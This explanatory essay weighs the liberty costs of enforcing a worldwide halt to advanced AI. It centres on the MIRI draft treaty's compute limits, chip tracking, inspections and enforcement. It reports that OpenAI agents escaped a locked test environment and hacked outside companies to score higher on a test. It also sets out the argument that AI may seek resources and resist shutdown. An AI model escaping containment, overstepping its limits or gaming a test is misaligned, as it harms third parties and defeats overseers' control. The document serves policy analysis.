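# Enforcing a worldwide halt to advanced AI: the cost to liberty and the value of preventing catastrophe

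## What is a global AI halt, and why do people disagree about its price?

A global AI halt would be an enforced, worldwide stop to the development of artificial intelligence beyond a set level. It would last until governments agreed that developers had met certain safety conditions, which could take decades. Supporters include AI researchers, campaigners and some human rights organisations. They think that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Many opponents accept that the danger is real but object to the loss of liberty, because enforcing a halt would require somebody to search for AI development worldwide, with the power to punish any company, laboratory or government that carried on.

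### Basic terms

In this debate, superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to persuasion and military planning. In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order rebranding AI in general as "Super Intelligence" across US federal agencies, as The News International reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). American officials who use the phrase may therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

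Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training creates an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text or solves practice problems well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes little compute, but companies produce enormous numbers of them. They also use finished models to help build new ones, so inference contributes to training.

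An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 of these chips about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A project of that size needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, which is why most plans for a halt start with compute.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, weakens legal limits on compute. If such methods halved the required compute every year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10²⁶, in three years. A legal limit set just below 10²⁷ would then no longer prevent anyone from building it.

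### Halts, pauses, speed limits and building bans

Public discussion often runs these together, although they need very different powers.

A pause is a stop with a short, stated length, such as six months or two years. A handful of companies could carry one out by agreement, and a company that cheated would gain only a few months. The enforcer could concentrate on the few laboratories that can train the most advanced models, and could stop enforcing when the pause ended.

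Under a speed limit, development continues more slowly. A law might require a company to wait some weeks after finishing a model before using it to improve the next one. To check this, inspectors need access inside the company to see when a training run ended and what staff then did with the model, but they do not need to know where every chip in the world is.

A ban on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, is even easier to enforce, since planning officers can see a construction site. Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief* (July 2026) that the push for a moratorium was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives. But existing data centres would keep running, methods would keep improving, and companies could build in other countries. A ban might slow AI and answer local complaints without preventing anyone from training a superintelligence.

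A global halt would have no set end date and would have to apply everywhere. Its enforcers would have to find secret government projects as well as commercial ones, and eventually worry about research that makes small amounts of compute more useful. The most detailed design is the MIRI agreement, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training, track chips and restrict dangerous research.

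### Why advocates want a halt, and want it everywhere

The argument for expecting catastrophe begins with how developers make AI. They train a model towards outputs that score well instead of programming its aims directly, and they cannot reliably tell from its internal numbers what it will pursue in situations that training did not cover. A system with almost any aim would do better by acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off. While the system is weaker than its developers, they can notice and correct this behaviour. Once it surpasses them at hacking, persuasion and planning, they may be unable to, and if they fail then, they get no second attempt.

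An incident in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence for this argument. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

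Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable, similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and the harm it describes falls far short of extinction. The incident does support one step of the advocates' argument, that trained systems will pursue a score past the boundaries people set for them. It does not settle whether developers can learn enough from failures in weaker systems to make stronger ones safe. Amodei thinks they can, and calls current models a gold mine of insight for doing so. Those who want a halt doubt that the lessons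 will carry over.

They also worry about timing. In recursive self-improvement, AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and progress could become too fast for anyone to check. Amodei said on 30 November that models cannot yet do this unaided but could "in the near future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

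If that reasoning is right, a halt in one country would fail, because a superintelligence that escaped control anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The country that stopped would lose its lead and its influence over how others proceeded, and its researchers and investors could move abroad. Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but does better by racing, whatever the others do.

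The comparison holds for a company or government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely. One that is convinced a race would end in extinction has no reason to race if others have stopped, and only needs to be sure that they have. So the force a halt requires depends partly on what the major powers believe. Inspections might be enough if their governments fear superintelligence, but otherwise a halt would need penalties, and perhaps the threat of something worse.

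### The worry about the enforcer

Opponents fear the powers that an authority would need to enforce a halt. It would have to know who owns powerful chips and how they use them, enter private and military sites, forbid certain research and overrule states that refused to comply. National governments have often abused such powers, but their subjects could sometimes flee, find support abroad or wait for a rival state to bring the regime down. No country would be outside the reach of a worldwide authority, so if it turned oppressive, it might become a permanent tyranny that nobody could overthrow or escape. A less extreme worry is mission creep, in which the authority uses its powers for purposes other than those they were granted for.

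Distrust of concentrated power is common even among those who build AI. OpenAI has written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and that power should not gather among a few companies, governments or individuals. OpenAI was explaining its own approach to AI and did not mention a halt, but the principle counts against a single enforcer of a halt as well as a single company that owns a superintelligence.

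Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, by contrast favours defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

A halt would also mean losing the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Someone who accepts that estimate will expect each year of a halt to lead to preventable deaths as well as lost liberties, and will want strong evidence of danger before agreeing to it.

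### The proposals of 2026

Most of the prominent calls of 2026 ask for something milder than a halt, and they are vague about enforcement.

On 28 July over 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to stop, but wanted the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Penalties and inspectors would come later, as part of whatever the effort produced. OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI and offered to help with the tools, in a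 response reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei's September essay went further, although he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way of such agreements.
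- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported Amodei's call, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objected to the essay, agreeing that commercial racing is dangerous but asking why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company was winning the race. Karpf was criticizing corporate control, but a treaty body raises the same question of who holds the power to set the pace and who can take it away.

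At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and does not halt development.

Civil society groups made the most sweeping demand. The Business and Human Rights Centre reported in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* that more than 60 organisations and experts had called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In early October the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda announced its support in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international network of groups that defend free expression, so some of the people who might be expected to fear a powerful enforcer fear frontier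 AI more. A moratorium is a real stop, but whether it is a pause or a halt depends on how long it lasts and what would end it. Either would need cross-border inspection if it applied worldwide.

Also in October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Their request is nearly the reverse of the moratorium because it centres on an enforcer and lets development continue under rules.

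In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a general halt or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise about safety, so he and advocates of a halt disagree largely about whether AI can be developed safely, which neither side can yet demonstrate.

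Amodei outlined US legislation in place of a pause. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace the most advanced development. He argued that any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He and his company had been more specific about sanctions in June. Amodei wrote then that government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's policy framework that month added civil penalties tied to a company's global revenue, rising with repeated violations, as Quartz (2026) reported. These are the powers of a national regulator, and they reach a foreign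 laboratory only if it does business in the country.

Anthropic's conduct shows how hard restraint is without such a regulator. Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competition. Anthropic still delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

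Also on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The idea had been circulating since at least early October, when it was much discussed at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, as Newton reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026). Laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

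They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better predictor scores lower. In general, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to each correct next word. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

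On paper, this proposal is closer to a halt than anything else the laboratories have offered, since development past a line would stop until developers met safety conditions, but it lacks enforcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The Decoder reported that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had earlier proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed. Such an organisation could check compliance, but only if states gave it access to laboratories that would rather keep their work secret.

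## What would a worldwide halt have to monitor and forbid?

The MIRI agreement has fifteen articles, which cover the details of limits and enforcement that Altman and Brockman left open. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as a text for governments to negotiate over, and call its numbers best guesses. Their conference version, published in July 2026, has the same main numbers.

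Each country that joined would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot look inside a computer for that ability, so most of the text deals with things they can count or visit, such as chips, arithmetic operations and employees. The parties would also presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that it only wanted a less capable system.

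### Limits on training

The rules for a training run depend on its total FLOP. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission and works under observation. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not recall those copies, but they could forbid people from improving them much.

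The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, well below current commercial practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead and leave a wide margin. Companies could keep running and selling their existing models but could not train successors on the same scale.

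Suppose a laboratory wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. It would first send its code and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of engineers and inspectors, and give them supervised access to all its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then visit the facility to check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to consent in writing. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a stop if its abilities looked worrying. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

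The technical body could also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work that its director considered safe. These could go above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the United States or China could veto any of them.

### The sixteen-chip limit

A developer with hidden chips could ignore all of this. The agreement therefore requires every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together over a network, or sit in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

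Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working out how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each training limit. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but adequate for much AI training. Suppose that the owner uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the chips' theoretical speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

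Reaching 10²² FLOP then takes 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, which is 731 days, or two years. The same sum for other cluster sizes shows why inspectors would begin with the largest data centres:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
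| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore train a model in the monitored range within a week without anyone noticing. The drafters accept this because they think models trained with 10²² FLOP are harmless under current methods. They want to prevent a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the same chips about two years, and few people would keep half a million dollars' worth of hardware busy that long to finish one illegal model.

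The calculation assumes that each violator works alone. If ten owners with 16 chips each could train one model together over the internet without losing speed, they could finish in 73 days. At present they would lose much of their speed, and the agreement bans research that would make such training easier.

The limit could also change. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), an August 2025 talk, described a draft that set the limit at eight chips. The published version of the draft mentions eight as a possible stricter limit later.

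### Finding the chips

Governments would begin by ordering owners to report their clusters and checking the reports against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with people who build and cool data centres. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them uses as much power as a small city. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers, and governments could pay people to hand over chips.

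These methods work much better on large sites than on small ones. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 are probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If one organisation gathered even 100,000 of these in one place, it could complete a banned run in under three hours, so inspectors could not ignore a missing stock of that size.

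The text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest. Negotiators would have to settle which deadline is binding, because a country that missed the 120-day deadline by accident might appear to be hiding clusters.

Owners would keep their property. Large data centres would be monitored where they were, while smaller clusters would usually move to a shared facility that their owners could use remotely. Each country would register the location, type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, since an owner might otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them in secret.

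### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors in them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher guessed in August 2025 that about three factories produced all the main processors for AI chips, which would mean that inspectors could follow every new chip by monitoring those factories. He admitted that the number was hard to check. China is also building its own supply chain.

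Under the agreement, inspectors would track AI chips from manufacture to installation in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but transferring chip-making machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a country that acquired them could leave the agreement and produce its own chips for years. The two powers could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

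Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines. Members would also need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, even if it had nothing to do with AI. This is one of the widest trade powers in the text and could affect makers of many ordinary electronic products.

Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most AI chips and its status is a central dispute between Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan treat a halt as it treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

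### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors would also have to find out what each declared cluster was doing, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a banned, more advanced model. The agreement lets them stay on site permanently, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the work their chips had done. Inspectors could rerun a sample elsewhere, and if the results matched, the declaration would probably be accurate.

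Limiting the connections between chips could reduce the need for such detailed checks. In large-scale training, groups of chips process different data and must repeatedly exchange the resulting adjustments to the model. Groups that only answer users' questions need to exchange little data. Slow connections between groups would therefore severely slow training but hardly affect inference. This safeguard would weaken if researchers learned to train with less communication, which is another reason for the ban on such research.

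The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used cameras and seals to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, and it now uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. A camera can show whether somebody has removed uranium from a room, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether or not its chips are training AI. Monitoring AI therefore depends more on measuring the computation itself.

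The most convenient tool would be a chip that reports its own use. The agreement also allows for remote deactivation, so that the United States and China could jointly switch off chips whose use they could not verify. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because the owner might be a government able to tamper with them. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that secure versions need two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would have to be present or the chips would have to stay off, since the agreement requires operators to power down any AI hardware that inspectors cannot verify.

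Checks on military and intelligence sites would be less intrusive. That would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but these are also the sites where a government could most easily run a secret project.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys methods for enforcing international AI agreements, including chip tracking, inspections and export controls. It assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems and whether people could break an agreement with consumer graphics cards. Even if the methods are technically feasible, states may therefore be unable to operate such a system.

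The agreement also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models could do little to help create superintelligence. That assumption is weaker at the end of 2026, given METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to detect prohibited uses of it, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would then need to know something about what people were asking AI to do, as well as whether a chip was training.

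### Rules for research

Because algorithmic progress would undermine a ceiling on compute, the agreement also restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training across scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body's research division would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue if officials could review it, and banned research. Members would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply controlled tools for it. A professor could break the rules just by teaching a banned technique. The drafters made the list of prohibitions long because a company in one country might hire someone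 in a second to operate chips in a third, and they wanted each government to be responsible for its part.

The agreement permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. But many training methods work as well for a medical model as for a chatbot. If a hospital's researchers found a way to train their system with a tenth of the compute, officials would have to decide whether to treat the work as permitted medical research or as banned research on training methods. The research division could change what was banned as methods changed, so a scientist might not know at the start of a project whether it would still be legal at the end.

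Each government would create or choose an agency to keep in touch with researchers working close to restricted research, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. To check on one another, American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers and people who had done restricted research in the past. The interviewee's own government could supervise. The technical body could monitor where these people worked, and the two countries could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

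Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe. They suggest that governments might explore whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence should be a crime against humanity. They also note that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and prison. That act made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. American courts have never settled whether this rule is compatible with free speech, so it is a doubtful precedent for a ban on publishing AI research.

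Payments could replace some punishment. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which gave them less reason to sell their knowledge abroad. A halt could include similar support for AI researchers who lost their jobs.

Scher called verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks". A large secret project would need many chips and people, so intelligence agencies would probably notice it. But a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might leave nothing for the agencies to find. Interviews and employment records would help only if officials already knew whom to watch, and would not help much if AI systems were doing the research.

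### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The council appoints the technical body's director for four years and may reappoint them once. The director could tighten the compute limits, the chip limit or the research rules immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either power could therefore block a lasting restriction or prevent the other from loosening one.

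Other countries would have much less influence. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore these proposals, and an amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed. A country could therefore join under one set of rules and later be bound by rules it had no vote on. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power, arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement responsive.

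The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. Both would also run their own intelligence operations to check compliance. The drafters think neither country would trust an international staff alone, and they are probably right. But the arrangement also gives the two governments a detailed view of every other country's computing industry, though the text requires inspectors to protect commercial and state secrets.

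People who reported hidden chips or secret research would be protected from retaliation, and member countries would have to offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements could not bar them from reporting.

If there were credible evidence of a secret site, a member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place a country has not declared. If the council agreed, that country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the country that asked would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

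Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The duty to admit inspectors would then be enforceable against weaker members but closer to a promise for the two strongest. A veto would still arouse suspicion, and the other power could act on its own intelligence, but inspectors could not establish whether a violation had occurred.

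### Force and withdrawal

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council ruled against the country, it could order extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, the text allows Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could take them against any country, whether or not it had joined the agreement, if there was credible evidence that somebody there was building superintelligence or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and other measures would have to come first unless time was short. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions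 for stopping. It could not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to change a government.

Under the text, the council would review an attack afterwards and would not have to approve it beforehand. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the conditions. But a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own agreement. The promise is also least believable where it matters most, between nuclear powers. A great power might strike a small state's data centre without starting a larger war, but an American strike in China, or a Chinese one in the United States, could lead to war between the two countries even if both had signed the text.

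Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way. They add that precedents show what is possible, not what will work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions did not stop its programme. The non-proliferation system has survived that failure, but if the drafters are right about superintelligence, a halt could not survive a similar one.

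A country could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters and chip-making machines. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with withdrawal terms this strict. They also considered switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters, but did not require them.

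The agreement has no end date. Its members would meet every three years to review how it was working. The drafters suggest in the paper that restrictions might end once researchers had succeeded for years in making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and once governments had strong controls on misuse. The articles don't include these conditions, so the halt would last until the members of the council agreed to end it.

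### A version with more voters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. A similar treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book. It has the same training limits, the same 16-chip rule and nearly the same provisions on force and withdrawal, and differs mainly in who would hold the power.

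Every member would have a vote in a conference that set policy and the budget. A council of 15 would oversee inspections, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority could order a challenge inspection, even over the objection of the country concerned. An amendment would fail if any member rejected it. The inspectors would keep reports of lawful training runs confidential instead of passing them to Washington and Beijing. A developer could begin training if the inspectors did not answer its application or ask for more time within 30 days.

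This version spreads power more widely, but the United States and China would have to concede more, since other countries could vote to send inspectors into their laboratories. It is also harsher in places. Officials could monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs, and the research restrictions extend beyond machine learning to every other kind of AI, whether or not it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. The MIRI agreement restricts research on other kinds of AI only when it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

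### Would a coalition be enough?

A halt is unlikely to include every country at the start. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled the chips could enforce a halt even if some countries refused to join. If the United States, China and their close allies were members, outsiders could not make advanced AI hardware or buy it legally. Their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. They could not rent computing power for banned work, because inspectors would monitor the coalition's data centres. Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies from helping banned projects abroad, and a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement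 to continue banned work would risk arrest.

Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could lose access to chips and to markets for their AI services. If one of them still approached superintelligence, the coalition could sabotage or destroy the project.

The danger from countries outside the halt depends on which countries they are. A small country without chips or chip factories could do little in the short term. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a rival with its own laboratories, engineers and emerging chip industry, so the plan needs China as a founding member. To a lesser extent, the plan also needs any country that already has a very large stock of chips.

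MIRI concedes that an agreement joined by only some countries would not remove the risk. Experts could move to countries outside it, where a few of them might make a large difference. Continued research there could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needed, although MIRI thinks a state with little compute would take many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. The first members would also carry the heaviest burden, because they would have the most outsiders to watch and the fewest partners to help.

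MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement with wartime alliances to explain why rivals would accept those burdens. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Governments that saw superintelligence as an equal or greater threat might likewise put their rivalry aside.

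The comparison supports the claim that enemies can cooperate, but those allies did not have to be persuaded that the threat existed, because Germany and Japan had already attacked them. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and some of the people who would have to stop building it believe it will bring them wealth and power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

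They therefore propose starting with smaller steps. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then exchange information about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then test ways of verifying limits before adopting the full agreement. Most of the early steps would be useful even to governments that never wanted a halt, but taking them first would also give both sides time to hide chips before inspections began.

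## Whose freedom would these controls restrict?

If governments moved from these early steps to the full agreement, its heaviest rules would apply to a few thousand people. Scher and colleagues estimated the number to see whether officials could keep track of everyone involved. They counted the 2,708 contributors that six companies listed for their leading models, allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no such lists, and arrived at about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Only a few hundred of them may be critical. David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a leading model.

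The estimates for larger groups are less precise. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The estimate of a million chip workers is the total number of employees at ten companies, including Samsung and Huawei, where many people make phones. There may be a few thousand researchers who matter to AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between a few million and tens of millions of people have at least basic AI skills, citing the 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the 4.8 million students of one online course.

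| Group | Approximate size | Main restrictions | Contact with foreign officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | 5,000 | banned research, monitored employment | interviews, auditors at work |
| Attendees of AI conferences | 70,000 | limits on publishing and teaching | interviews for some |
| Employees of chip companies | 1 million | ban on designing better AI chips | inspectors in factories |
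| People with basic AI skills | up to tens of millions | limits on training and research | rare |
| Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | unknown | registration, monitoring, lost uses | inspectors on site |
| Users of AI services | much of the public | no better general models | none, unless inspectors see their data |
| People in states without a council seat | about 6.5 billion | rules that others can change | depends on local industry |

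American law offers the best-documented test of these costs, because Congress and the courts have already dealt with nuclear secrets, encryption and foreign weapons inspectors. A treaty would not remove the Constitution's limits. Four Supreme Court justices took this view in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), and the Court later endorsed it. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, so a researcher in Beijing would have far less protection against the same rules.

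### Privacy

Some American businesses are already under permanent inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, as Scher and colleagues point out, and slaughterhouses may not operate without federal meat inspectors on site. Unlike a slaughterhouse, a data centre that runs chatbots holds private material, such as the public's medical questions or a law firm's drafts.

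Inspectors' methods would determine how much of this they see. Measurements of power and network traffic reveal almost nothing about any one user. Rerunning a sample of the declared work could reveal a lot, because inspectors would need a user's question to reproduce a chatbot's answer. Scher and colleagues want verification methods that are secure and, where possible, narrow enough to keep sensitive user data from inspectors. Users would have to rely on those methods more than on any promise of confidentiality, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both the US and Chinese governments, including any questions from American users.

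People who buy small numbers of chips would lose less. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, according to MIRI, so someone buying a gaming computer would notice no change. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every chip above that size but left it out, partly because they expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments have found the larger clusters.

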